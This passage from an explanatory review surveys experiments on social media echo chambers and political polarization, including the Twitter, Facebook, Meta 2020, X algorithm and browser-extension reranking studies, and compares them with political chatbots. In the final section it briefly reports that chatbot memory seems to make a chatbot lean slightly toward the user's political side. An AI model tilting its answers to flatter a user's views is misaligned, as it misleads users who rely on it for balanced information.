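In 2001 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Republic.com*, a book about what happens when people can filter everything they read. In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) praised the internet for letting people learn quickly and find others who share their interests, wherever they live. But the same freedom lets them avoid opposing views. The biggest problem, he said in an interview published by Harvard Law School, is group polarization, in which people who listen to others like themselves become more extreme and more confident. In 2011, Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* added that a website's algorithm could do the filtering for people.

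The echo chamber hypothesis claims that people online mostly see views like their own, and that this makes them more extreme or more hostile to the other side. Political scientists call the hostility affective polarization and measure it as the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. It can grow even if nobody changes their opinion on any policy.

Sunstein supported his argument with an experiment in Colorado, described in Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*. He and his colleagues brought together liberals from Boulder and, separately, conservatives from Colorado Springs to discuss subjects such as climate change and same-sex civil unions. An experiment like this can show what happens when like-minded people talk to each other, but not how much of their time online people spend that way, because the researchers decided who talked to whom.

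Later browsing records give the first claim some support. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy analysed which news sites Americans visited in 2017 and 2018. He used an index from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that different people's news is further apart in political slant. Sites people reached through social media scored 0.28, compared with 0.21 for sites they visited directly and 0.18 for those they found through search engines. But Levy also found that the average person reached only 4% of news sites through Facebook, so a one-sided feed didn't necessarily mean one-sided news overall.

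### What could the early studies not show?

Most early evidence for the second claim came from experiments with partisan television. The Polarization Research Lab describes one in which participants watched a randomly chosen clip, such as a non-political story or a political story from a channel aligned with their party. In *Why Do Partisan Media Polarize Viewers?*, Levendusky (2013) found that partisan programmes made people with fairly extreme views even more extreme. He could still detect the effect several days later.

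A clip shown in a survey can change the people who watch it, just as an assigned chat with a chatbot can. But the experiments that gave viewers a remote control showed that many would avoid such a clip if they could.

Other researchers compared people with different media habits, but such comparisons can't separate the effect of a programme from people's reasons for watching it. For example, Fox News viewers who know little about foreign policy might know just as little if the channel didn't exist, according to an article from the Cultural Cognition Project.

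Levy later estimated how misleading such comparisons are. Facebook users with more one-sided feeds were more hostile to the other party, but his experiment suggested that the feed caused only about 26% to 34% of that relationship. If users with one-sided feeds felt 10 degrees colder towards the other party than other users did, on a 100-degree scale, the feed would account for about 3 degrees. The other 7 would come from differences between the people who have such feeds and those who don't. The estimate is imprecise, but researchers who compare heavy and light chatbot users could easily make an error of similar size.

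### A month of posts from the other side

If echo chambers polarize people, hearing from the other side should bring them closer together. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random selection of each party $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts.

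At the end, everyone answered ten policy questions on a seven-point scale. Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points (0.11 SD) more conservative than those who had not. Democrats who had received it were 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The posts did not bring the parties closer, and they seemed to push Republicans further from Democrats.

Bail and colleagues also report that the effect grew with how closely Republicans followed the account, from 0.19 points among those who followed it throughout to 0.60 among those who answered every weekly question correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures attribute the whole effect of the offer to the people who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance automatically produces a larger effect. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans who received the offer met the stricter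 definition. The 0.60 is correct only if the account had no effect on the other 263, although 128 of them also followed it for the whole month. The safest estimate is the 0.12 points for everyone who received the offer.

The experiment improved on the television studies by using real posts for a month on a platform people already used. But Bail and colleagues still paid participants for their attention, and they acknowledge that users might ignore such messages without payment. Levy points out that they also asked participants to turn off Twitter's algorithm so that the posts would appear. Nor could they tell whether Republicans were reacting to the opposing arguments, to the politicians who made them or to seeing more politics.

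Chatbots that argue against people's views have mostly persuaded them to move closer to the chatbot's position. Perhaps a polite reply to someone's own reasons is more persuasive than a politician's post written for supporters. The number of messages may matter too, because a month of 24 posts a day could irritate people in a way that one conversation doesn't. No chatbot experiment has exposed people to open political argument for that long, so we can't yet tell which explanation is better.

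### Four weeks without Facebook

Researchers learn little about a platform's overall effects by changing one account in a feed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied those effects by paying randomly chosen Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Earlier experiments on Facebook were much smaller and mostly unrelated to politics. In one that Allcott and colleagues list, 63 students looked at either their own profile or a mirror for three minutes. In another, 84 women either browsed Facebook or researched ocelots for 20 minutes.

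The new experiment had fewer than 2,000 participants, but it lasted long enough for people to change their habits. Those who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported greater well-being, but their news knowledge was 0.19 SD lower. They were also less politically polarized on the researchers' index.

That last result depends on what counts as polarization. Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, objects in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the index included how much news people saw from their own side, which may cause polarization but isn't a form of it. Without that measure, the effect on the index was no longer statistically significant. The gap in how warmly people felt toward the two parties shrank by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale, which was not significant either.

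The loss of knowledge may explain why people's positions on issues became less polarized. Messing suggests that people who don't know where the parties stand on an issue will be less sure of their own position. In that case, people would agree more only because they were paying less attention to politics, which is not the improvement critics of Facebook hope for.

Zhao and colleagues ran a trial in which people gave up AI assistants. In a similar trial on political views, researchers would have to record what participants used instead, since a search engine, a newspaper and a friend could each affect those views differently.

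### New outlets in an ordinary feed

Levy changed what people saw on Facebook without paying them to read it. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American users completed a survey, and at the end he randomly offered each of them four liberal news outlets, four conservative ones or none. About half of those offered outlets subscribed to at least one, using the usual "like" button. They received no reminders after that, and chose what to read from the posts Facebook's algorithm showed them.

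Over the next two weeks, people who were offered opposing outlets saw an average of 31 extra posts from them. Visits to those outlets' websites rose from 1.7 per person to about 3. So people were willing to read news from the other side if it appeared in front of them. But Facebook's algorithm showed them fewer posts from opposing outlets than from outlets that matched their politics, even when they had subscribed to both.

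About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. The outlets had no detectable effect on political opinions, and even the upper end of the plausible range was less than 1% of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Affective polarization was 0.03 SD lower among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered matching ones. For people who subscribed because of the offer, the estimated difference was 0.06 SD, or about 1 degree on the 100-degree scale. By comparison, the gap in warmth between the parties had grown by roughly 4 to 11 degrees in 20 years.

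Levy found no strong effect on factual knowledge. He suggests that people learned some of the other side's reasons and came to dislike that side less, but didn't find the reasons good enough to change their minds. Most political chatbot experiments measure only opinions about a policy or a candidate. Researchers could therefore miss such an effect, or mistake a change in opinion for a change in how people feel about their opponents.

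The result also differs from the one on Twitter, where opposing posts made Republicans more conservative. News outlets may annoy people less than politicians do, but the freedom to ignore the posts probably matters too. A conservative who can't stand MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel, would decline Levy's offer or scroll past the channel's posts, but might read similar posts for $11. If such people react worst to opposing views, paying participants to read those views will produce a backlash that seldom occurs outside the experiment.

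In their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues also changed what people saw during ordinary use, but they did so on a new platform and paid people to use it. In a closer equivalent to Levy's experiment, researchers would alter the chatbots people already use, tell them about the change and let them reverse it.

### When leaving Facebook made attitudes worse

*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) brought the deactivation experiment to Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. The researchers asked a random half of participants to leave Facebook for one week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Arguments about the war are particularly intense then, so the researchers predicted that people who left would think better of other ethnic groups.

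People who left Facebook thought worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, by 0.24 SD. Those who left had spent more time with friends and family, who often belong to the same ethnic group. Asimovic and colleagues found the negative effect only in less ethnically mixed towns, where Facebook may have been one of the few places to encounter members of other groups. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and only 353 people finished the study. About 60% of those asked to leave Facebook completed it, compared with 75% of those asked to stay, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

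In *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect on ethnic attitudes. The difference between people with more and less mixed social circles reappeared only among those who took part in 2021. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that leaving Facebook in France had essentially no effect on feelings towards other parties, ideological groups or people of immigrant background. The Bosnian result is therefore a poor basis for a general rule that Facebook improves relations between groups, but it does show why researchers need to know whom people talk to offline.

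| Experiment | Change and duration | Political opinions | Feelings towards the other side | Knowledge of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Opposing posts on Twitter, 1 month | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative, Democrats no detectable change | Not reported | Not reported |
| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook, 4 weeks | Less polarized on issues | No significant change | 0.19 SD lower |
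| Levy | New outlets on Facebook, 2 months | No detectable change | 0.03 SD less polarized with opposing outlets than with matching ones | No strong effect |
| Asimovic and colleagues | No Facebook, 1 week | Not reported | 0.24 SD lower regard for other ethnic groups | 0.27 SD lower |

### Why the experiments answer different questions

An experiment that shows people one opposing article measures that article's effect on those who read it. An experiment that changes people's feeds measures the effect of a different mix of posts, including the ones they ignore. An experiment that has people leave a platform measures the combined effect of losing everything on it, political or not, and of whatever they do instead.

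Suppose each article from the other party makes a reader 1 degree warmer towards it, and each article from her own party makes her 1 degree colder. In a normal week, her Facebook feed leads her to read six articles from her own side and four from the other, which leaves her 2 degrees colder. Researchers who showed her a single opposing article would find an effect of +1. They would find +2 if they added two opposing articles to her week, or if she left Facebook and read nothing. But if she left and spent the time watching a television channel that made her 3 degrees colder, the effect of leaving would be −1.

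All these results would be correct, although they seem to conflict on whether the feed is harmful. Correct results about chatbots can also seem to conflict. A survey experiment may find that one conversation is very persuasive, while a trial that takes the chatbot away finds no change because people get similar arguments from a search engine.

Deactivation experiments also leave nearly everyone else on the platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger study with Facebook's owner, Meta, published as *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024). They warn that removing a platform for many people at once could have different effects, for example by changing what the news media cover. Their warning applies equally to studies of people who give up a chatbot while their friends keep using it.

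### A feed delivers and a chatbot answers

An important limit of comparing social media with chatbots is that a feed shows people political content they didn't ask for, while a chatbot mostly answers their questions. In Levy's control group, people saw an average of 2,335 Facebook posts in two weeks, of which 266 (about one in nine) came from leading news outlets. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, fewer than 1% of conversations were about the coming elections.

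This makes it much easier to reach people through a feed. Levy's offer added 31 posts from opposing outlets to the average person's feed in two weeks, even though half the people declined it. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued its side in only about one conversation per person in eight weeks. The comparison is rough because Levy's posts could be about anything and the chatbot had a single subject. But a feed can show people a post without waiting for a chance to raise the subject in conversation.

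However, each contact with a feed is usually weaker than a conversation with a chatbot. Someone scrolling past a headline may not read it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure wants the answer and will probably read several paragraphs. A feed could therefore have small effects on many people, including those with little interest in politics, while a chatbot could have larger effects on the few who ask. The average effect across all users might still be the same.

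In both the United States and Bosnia, people who left Facebook knew less about the news, presumably because they had been learning there about events they would not have looked up. Losing a chatbot might reduce this kind of knowledge less, since people mostly use one to learn things they already wanted to know.

A feed also shows people what others think. In Bosnia, Facebook may have connected people with members of other ethnic groups, which a chatbot can't do in the same way. Researchers therefore can't predict how chatbots will affect hostility between groups directly from Facebook experiments.

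Chatbots can also become more like feeds, as Velez and colleagues' chatbot did when its daily digest began to include economic news. If companies send users more news and suggestions they didn't ask for, the experiments on feeds will become a better guide to the effects of chatbots.

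## What did the experiments inside Facebook and Instagram show?

In 2020, academics working with Meta changed what tens of thousands of Americans saw on Facebook and Instagram around the presidential election. The experiments changed people's feeds a great deal but had little or no effect on their political attitudes. Meta's records also showed how much content all American Facebook users see from their own political side, which no survey could have measured. Critics have disputed how independent the research was and what its null results prove.

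### Who decided what?

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study paired Meta researchers with 17 academics. Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other 15. Stroud and Tucker came recommended by the founders of Social Science One, an initiative that sets up partnerships between companies and universities, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*.

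Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no pay from the company. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, explain that the team preregistered its analysis, recording which outcomes it would test, and how, before it had any data. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block a result. However, the academics never held the raw data. Meta's staff wrote the code that processed the data, and the academics checked that code.

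Meta recruited participants with invitations at the top of their feeds. For the experiments that altered Facebook feeds, it invited 14.6 million users, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part. They knew their feeds might change, but not how. The research organization NORC surveyed them before and after the election, and Meta recorded what they saw and clicked. Because volunteers differ from other users, the researchers gave more weight to participants from groups that had rarely joined.

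### Large changes in feeds, small changes in attitudes

Three experiments changed users' feeds for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the platforms' ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment that removed posts other users had reshared. Nyhan and colleagues reduced how many posts users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics.

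Two further experiments covered the last weeks of the campaign. In a study published in 2024, Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political advertisements from people's feeds.

| Change and duration | What it did to people's use or feeds | Political attitudes |
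|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, 3 months | On Facebook, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources and nearly 50% less uncivil content | No significant change in polarization |
| No reshared posts, 3 months | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarization |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources, 3 months | Their share of the feed fell from 53.7% to 36.2% | No significant change on eight measures |
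| No Facebook or Instagram, 5 weeks longer than the control group | Daily use fell by about 83% | No significant change in polarization |
| No political advertisements, 6 weeks | From an average of 23 a week on Facebook and 6 on Instagram to none | No significant change in polarization or views of the candidates |

The chronological feed, which some critics of Facebook had proposed as a remedy for polarization, reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, according to Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). It also reduced the share of posts from the other side, from 20.7% to 18.7%. With this feed, people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube.

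Without reshared posts, people spent about 5% less time on Facebook. They saw less dubious political content, but also less real news. They also knew less about recent news, although the researchers were unsure whether this would hold for all Facebook users.

Nyhan and colleagues made the most direct test of the echo chamber hypothesis, with 23,377 Facebook users. On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the posts that replaced them came from sources with no clear political leaning, while the share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. People in the treatment group also became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

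The estimated effect was no larger than 0.03 standard deviations for seven of the eight attitude measures, including affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues also tested whether some groups reacted differently, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge. None of the 272 results was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

One likely reason is that most Facebook posts aren't about politics. The treatment removed about 51 like-minded posts a day. If 7% of them were political, about the share in the typical American user's feed, people saw only three or four fewer political posts a day from their own side. They also kept hearing about the election from television, friends and other websites.

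Allcott and colleagues tested a larger change, leaving the platform, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay away for one week. Leaving Facebook reduced an index of political participation by 0.167 SD, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. It didn't detectably affect whether they voted. Knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 SD, but people may also have become slightly better at recognizing false stories.

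The advertising experiment had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Allcott and colleagues found that parties mostly showed advertisements to their own supporters, and that undecided voters saw fewer than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential advertisements on Facebook, 46% were meant to raise donations and only 26% to persuade. This makes the lack of an effect on opinions less surprising. It also means that the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a campaign aimed persuasive messages at undecided voters.

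### What could only the company's records show?

Meta could count how often people saw posts they agreed with, which few people could report accurately in a survey. Its software also estimated each user's political leaning, which allowed Nyhan and colleagues to classify sources for all 231 million American adults who used Facebook each month.

The typical user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one in five, or more than 40 million of the country's 231 million users, got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. The echo chamber hypothesis is therefore partly right about what people see. Most users see far more from their own side than from the other, but only a minority see almost nothing else.

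*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023) reports a more detailed analysis of political news, using combined data on 208 million users. The researchers compared the news people could have seen, given their friends, pages and groups, with the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they clicked on, liked or shared. They measured segregation as a difference between audiences:

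segregation = conservative share of the audience for news that conservatives see − conservative share of the audience for news that liberals see

The researchers found that segregation was about 0.35 for the news in people's feeds. Segregation would be 0.35 if, for example, the average conservative saw news from sites whose audience was 70% conservative, and the average liberal saw news from sites whose audience was 35% conservative. It was lower for the news people could have seen and higher for the news they reacted to. News from pages and groups was more segregated than news from friends. Conservatives had a large set of news sources that almost no liberals saw, and most of the stories that fact-checkers had rated false circulated there.

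Messing disputes that the algorithm caused the increase in segregation between what people could have seen and what they saw. He argues that ranking makes no difference to segregation when researchers compare individual articles instead of whole websites. He also cites the supplement to Guess and colleagues' paper, which reports that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. Since the ranking increased like-minded posts overall, the extra posts must have been mainly nonpolitical.

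The project was unusual because it combined records like these with random assignment and surveys of the same people.

### Did emergency changes distort the results?

After the election, Meta made temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) counted 63 such changes and noted that they overlapped with the chronological feed experiment. The control group's feed was therefore no longer Facebook's normal feed.

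Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after 3 November. They concluded that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could explain less than a quarter of the difference between the feeds. The algorithmic feed had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed, a difference of 41%. The changes could have affected about seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. If they removed 24% of untrustworthy posts from the algorithmic feed in those weeks, it would otherwise have had about 68, a difference of 32%. But the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently,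 and Bagchi and colleagues note that false claims may have surged after the election, which would affect their 24% estimate.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned in their original paper that another algorithm could give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reported that they stood by their conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

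Both sides can be right. Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, so the experiment correctly measured the difference between two feeds in late 2020. But it can't show how the chronological feed would compare with Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month, when the algorithm might show people more misinformation.

Meta also cut short the advertising experiment when it unexpectedly stopped running political advertisements on 4 November. The researchers had planned to continue the experiment into December. Bagchi and colleagues argue that companies should have to disclose major changes to their algorithms, because a company that knows researchers are studying it could temporarily improve its product. They don't show that Meta did this, and Meta had an obvious reason to act against false claims of fraud at that time.

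### How independent were the researchers?

Wagner watched the project for three years, sitting in on 350 online meetings and interviewing 41 people. In Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he calls the research trustworthy but says other companies and academics should not copy the arrangement. The academics had "independence by permission", because Meta decided what they could do.

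Meta could turn down requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics invent new features that might reduce polarization, so they could only test changes that were already possible. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that it wasn't available to them. After the journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that other members of the project were using such data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

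Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first headlines were therefore mostly good news for the company. But the academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's other studies and easier to publish in leading journals.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". That fairly describes how they analysed and published the experiments. Preregistration and final control of the text make it hard for a company to turn an unwelcome result into a null one. But they don't stop a company from influencing which questions researchers ask, and Wagner's examples mostly concern that kind of influence.

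The academics' earlier links to Meta are a smaller concern. The disclosures for *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* list six academic co-authors who had received research grants from the company. Wagner notes that some of the team were longtime critics of Facebook.

### No detectable effect or no effect?

When the first papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" do not cause harmful affective polarization or meaningfully affect political attitudes. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that academics on the project disagreed with Meta's account. Wagner told Hendrix that Clegg's claims went beyond the evidence, and that no serious researcher had blamed polarization on social media alone.

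A null result rules out only effects above a certain size, which differs between experiments and outcomes. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.062. Allcott and colleagues did not count this as significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested. But affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so a reduction of 0.031 SD would equal about a year and a half of growth.

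The result for votes was also uncertain. Among participants who left Facebook, Trump's share of the vote for the two main candidates was an estimated 1.16 percentage points lower. This narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The difference may be due to chance, but it is not evidence that Facebook had no effect on how people voted.

For campaigns, even a very small effect can be worth paying for. The advertising experiment could rule out only returns above 30 votes per $1,000 spent on Facebook advertisements. An earlier study estimated that television advertising won about 6 votes per $1,000. Facebook advertisements could therefore be several times as cost-effective as television, or useless, and the experiment would probably have found no significant effect in either case.

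A study of this length also could not detect some effects. Many participants had used Facebook for years, and three months with a different feed may not undo the effects of that use. Nyhan and colleagues add that seeing more like-minded content could polarize people even if seeing less of it doesn't make them less polarized. For ethical reasons, they tested only the effect of seeing less.

Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, and Schroeder (2023) argue in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* that people's survey answers about settled attitudes rarely change after short-term changes to a product. They would also ask people about particular experiences, such as seeing divisive posts. They are more concerned that politicians and publishers produce divisive content because the algorithm rewards it. Changing one person's feed leaves those rewards in place, so an experiment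 on individual users can't measure how the rewards affect society.

The null results are still informative despite these objections, because the surveys were sensitive enough to detect that people who left Facebook knew less about the news and took part in politics less. If the feed had been strongly polarizing people from week to week, the same surveys should have shown that too. Guess's summary, quoted by the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023), is closer to the evidence than Clegg's. He said the algorithms substantially shape what people experience on the platforms, but there was "limited evidence" of an effect on their attitudes and behaviour elsewhere.

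Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such experiments. The estimates may be precise, but they come from Facebook in the autumn of 2020, during a presidential election and a pandemic, so it is unclear how long that conclusion holds.

### What chatbot research still lacks

No AI company has published an experiment like these on its users' political views. Velez and colleagues had to build their own platform. OpenAI's four-week trial of ChatGPT didn't measure political views, and Anthropic's pilot let outside groups study the company's records without changing anything for its users.

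Companies have little reason to go further. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics notes in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that real-world experiments on a platform generally need its cooperation, which researchers rarely get. A chatbot company could ask users for consent, then switch off the chatbot's memory for a random half of those who agree during a campaign. Memory seems to make the chatbot lean slightly towards the user's side, and researchers could then test whether that lean affects opinions. They would also need a dated record of every change to the model and its instructions, to avoid another dispute like the one over Facebook's emergency measures.

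Such an experiment would have to be very large. Pew's survey suggests that about one in six chatbot users was getting election information from chatbots shortly before the 2026 midterms. If the change affected only those people, and moved them by 0.1 SD, the average effect across all users would be 0.017 SD. Nyhan and colleagues had more than 23,000 participants, and the smallest effect on affective polarization they could reliably detect was 0.019 SD. A company could make the study more sensitive by inviting only people who had already asked its chatbot about politics.

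## Why did later experiments on feeds find effects?

Researchers working without the platforms' help have found that changing a feed can slightly shift political opinions or feelings towards the other party. On X, people who switched the algorithm on moved to the right on several current issues, but people who switched it off did not move to the left. In two other experiments, software reordered participants' feeds or replaced some of the posts in them, and participants became a little less hostile to the other party. Several differences from the Meta experiments could explain these results, but researchers have good evidence for only some of these explanations.

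### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Participants in the Meta experiments already had the algorithmic feed, so Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of removing it. In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. In "For you", the default, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this choice to test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

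The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who answered the final survey, 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed before the study and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers treated these groups as two experiments, and in each they compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to keep the one they had. The figures below are effects of assignment, in percentage points (people per hundred).

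| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

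All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions on policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 SD to the right, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21, and switching off moved them 0.017 SD, also to the right. The margin of error for switching off allows for a move to the left of only about 0.03 SD, so the missing reversal is not just a result of too few participants.

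Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

### Why didn't switching off reverse the effect?

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence lasts because it leads people to follow new accounts. Some participants installed software that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one. Political activists had a larger share of the algorithmic feed (27%, compared with 22% of the chronological feed), and so did conservative posts (17%, compared with 15%). Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones, but their share was nearly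 the same in both feeds.

People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm with those of people who had never switched it on. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the first group's feeds. This estimate comes from a small group, and its plausible range is about 3 to 16 points.

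People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts. They saw more posts from news organizations and fewer from liberal activists, but the amount of conservative content they saw did not change detectably. If conservative content had moved opinions to the right, switching the algorithm off did little to reduce people's exposure to it.

The weak point in this explanation is that the two results come from different people, since nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who started with the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the difference between the two results. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who like to control what they see may both choose the chronological feed and react differently to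 an algorithm.

### Changing a feed without the company

X's users could choose only between the two feeds the company offered. To test other feeds, researchers use a browser extension, a small program that people add to their browser. When a participant opens X, the company's server sends a batch of posts to the browser. The extension intercepts the batch and sends the text to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each post. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the browser displays them. This takes a few seconds at most. The control group's posts also go through the researchers' server but come back unchanged, so both groups have the same delay.

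In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension on X during the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign. Their model checked political posts for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them. Before the researchers changed the feeds, hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

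In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team deleted no posts because of possible concerns about censorship. In a second experiment with 529 people, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, and participants saw 23% more. The researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the extra ones from other participants' feeds.

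After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did (0.2 to 4.8). Both ranges almost reach zero, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But chance would rarely produce the predicted shift in two separate experiments, and ratings that participants gave while scrolling showed similar effects. Participants also reported changes in anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey a day after the experiment ended. The researchers did no later survey, so they don't know how long the change in warmth lasted.

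### Five feeds on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method for longer and on more platforms. They invited other researchers to propose feeds that might reduce hostility, had experts judge the entries, and tested three of them along with two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used an extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, except in a control group, whose feeds it left alone. By the final survey in January, most participants outside the control group had been seeing their new feeds for three to four months.

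| Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|
| Adds posts from reliable news organizations of varied political leaning | −0.044 SD |
| Moves constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042 SD |
| Replaces political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about the parties | −0.020 SD |
| Moves constructive posts up | −0.015 SD |
| Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 SD |
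| All five together | −0.027 SD |

Only the first two changes and the combined result are statistically significant. Each feed's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.035 SD, so the ranking of the five could easily be due to chance. The combined effect is plausibly between about 0.003 and 0.05 SD. One part of it, a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one, was not significant on its own at the usual threshold.

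Stray and colleagues compare this to the 2.1 degrees in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, but that experiment measured only warmth towards the other party, while the later study measured the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other party. The gap shrank partly because people seemed to cool towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party probably rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

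The new feeds had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or well-being. Even the people who received extra news did not know more about current events. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD). They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook but about 20 seconds more on X, so a less polarizing feed doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

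### Whom do browser extensions miss?

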